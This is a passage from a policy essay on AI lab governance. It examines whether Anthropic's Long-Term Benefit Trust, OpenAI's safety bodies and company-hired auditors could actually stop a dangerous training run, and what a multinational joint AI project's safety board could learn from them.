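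To stop a training run they considered reckless, Anthropic's trustees would first have to learn about it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the charter in force before the share offering required the company to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary training run inside the company might not trigger notice. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors, who are not their delegates and must also weigh shareholders' profits. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore profits when they decide on safety, under the terms with the attorneys general.

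Even if the trustees have chosen well, four out of seven is a thin majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the trust's four directors independently has an 80% chance of supporting a halt, and that the other three directors oppose it. All four votes are needed, so the chance of a halt is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If the trust elected five directors and the other two opposed the halt, four of the five votes would be enough, and the chance would be about 74%.

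With one of the trust's seats empty, the board could split three to three. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive would usually break the tie, so the person who proposed the run could also decide the vote on it. A joint AI project that gives its board's chair a casting vote should treat every tie as a refusal.

The trustees can remove a director whose vote they disagree with and elect another. This gives them strong power over several years, but a training run may be over within weeks, before they have agreed on a replacement and the new director has understood the evidence.

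Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience in an industry that needs regulators' approval, but neither member is a machine learning researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers such as METR for that expertise.

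The directors would also face financial pressure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week. The company would owe this even if it stopped training new models, although it could still use much of the computing power to serve customers with older ones. Anthropic also expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so it can afford a pause better than most companies.

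The trust is not known to have stopped a model, and it has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026. For the nine-state project, it is a better template for the body that appoints a safety board than for the board itself. Trustees with no stake in the project could choose the board's members, but the board would still need the power to refuse a run directly.

### Who can overrule the trust

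Anthropic has called the trust an experiment. In the 2023 version, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company argued that it needed a way to correct mistakes in an untried design. It raised the required majority as the trust gained power.

Critics thought this could make the trust meaningless. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Fried agrees that the shareholders' power restrains the trustees, but he likes it for that reason. He told Gioino that it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who want to keep their positions will back off if investors really object.

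Both sides therefore expect the trustees to behave in much the same way. Whether that is good depends on how often the trustees would be right to resist investors. Their willingness to compromise is reassuring if the main danger is another dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But if the main danger is a company that cannot stop a profitable but dangerous model, the trustees are likely to give way in exactly the cases for which Anthropic created the trust.

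The complaint about secrecy is now out of date. Anthropic published the trust agreement in October 2026 as an exhibit to its S-1, along with an agreement among the founders, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The share offering also changed who could plausibly overrule the trust. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general votes. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so the other shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority without them. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. If he is right, the trust's independence now depends less on outside investors and more on the company's founders and employees.

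At OpenAI, employees had to threaten to leave to reverse a board decision. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. Many of them joined because they were worried about AI, so their vote could protect the trust. But much of their wealth is in Anthropic's shares, and they may be reluctant to support a refusal that would cost them a large part of it. If a joint AI project lets its staff vote on the safety board's future, it should at least make sure their pay does not depend on the next model.

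The founders will not hold their majority forever. Lichtenberg reports that their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining, and that it is voted in line with the public's votes whenever most of the founders cannot agree. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may become much more powerful in ten or twenty years, but that will not help if the most dangerous models arrive before then.

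| Body | What it can stop | Main limit | Known public refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Important releases, by refusing approval | Microsoft could run a model without it | None; Microsoft bypassed it in 2022 |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Releases | Most members also sit on the company's board | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Nothing directly; it elects and removes directors | Founders and employees can overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading | None |

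### Auditors that the companies hire

All of these bodies depend heavily on what the companies tell them. Outside auditors could help. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire some by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord they signed in September. The companies also have to set up internal safety teams and settle minimum standards for their internal controls. The standards are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

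The companies are to hire the auditors themselves, which normally means they also choose and pay them. An auditor who finds too many problems could lose the contract to one who finds fewer. There are only six clients, and some own parts of others. For example, Google and Nvidia both bought Anthropic shares in November, so an auditor who upset Anthropic might also worry about losing work from Google and Nvidia.

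An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

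The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, and repeating the measurement is cheap. But vague standards make it easier for an auditor to please a client without lying outright, so the problem could well be worse in AI.

A joint project could copy the better system fairly easily. The nine governments would pay into a fund, and someone other than the managers would assign auditors to each training run. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests.

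Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. An accountant who refuses to approve a listed company's accounts can cause the company serious trouble, because the law requires audited accounts. The six AI companies made only a voluntary commitment, and an auditor's bad report would not by itself keep a model off the market. A joint project's charter could require a completed audit before the board gives its approval.

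### What carries over to a joint project

The nine-state project would depend on its staff as much as OpenAI did. If 700 engineers resigned after a refusal, the governments would come under enormous pressure to reverse it. How much pressure would depend heavily on where those engineers could go. Under Forethought's plan, members ban frontier training outside the project, so no company in a member state could offer to hire them all, as Microsoft did. A project like the EFAI, whose members continue to support their own AI companies, would be more vulnerable to mass resignations. Either project could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing salaries during a pause and explaining a refusal to the staff on the day the board announces it.

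Member states could undo a refusal in the same way by withholding money. OpenAI's directors had no control over Microsoft's computing power, and the safety board would have none over member states' contributions. A country that provides half of the budget in monthly payments can threaten to stop paying after every refusal. To prevent this, members could commit their contributions several years ahead and put them in an account that no single government can freeze.

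The board would also have to get its information from more than one person. Toner has said that OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, so it is hard to see how they were supervising it. Their legal control over the company did not give them reliable information, and a treaty would not give it to the board either.

It is hard to tell whether these companies' safety bodies would work, because nobody has publicly seen one stop a model. A joint project could test its own board before a crisis. In the project's first year, the board could order a two-day halt to a small training run without warning the managers. It would learn whether the chips actually stop, who contacts whom, and which government objects first. The managers would lose a little time and would know that the halt might be a drill, but they would still have to practise obeying the board.

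Other parts of the companies' record apply less well to a joint project, because shareholders are not states. Investors mostly share the aim of a valuable company, so at OpenAI they could join forces with the staff within days. Nine governments will often disagree, and some may welcome a safety board's refusal if it slows down another member. This should make the board harder to defeat than a company's directors, except when all nine fear the same rival. But an unhappy host state can change the law or send soldiers into the data centre, whereas an unhappy shareholder can only sell its shares or sue.

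Companies also answer to regulators, as OpenAI did when it restructured and Anthropic did when it sold shares to the public. A project created by treaty might never need a regulator's permission, and it could be immune from lawsuits. Its member states would have to create that outside pressure themselves. They could, for instance, place the project under the host country's safety law, as ITER's members did, and give every member the right to take a breach of the charter to an international court.
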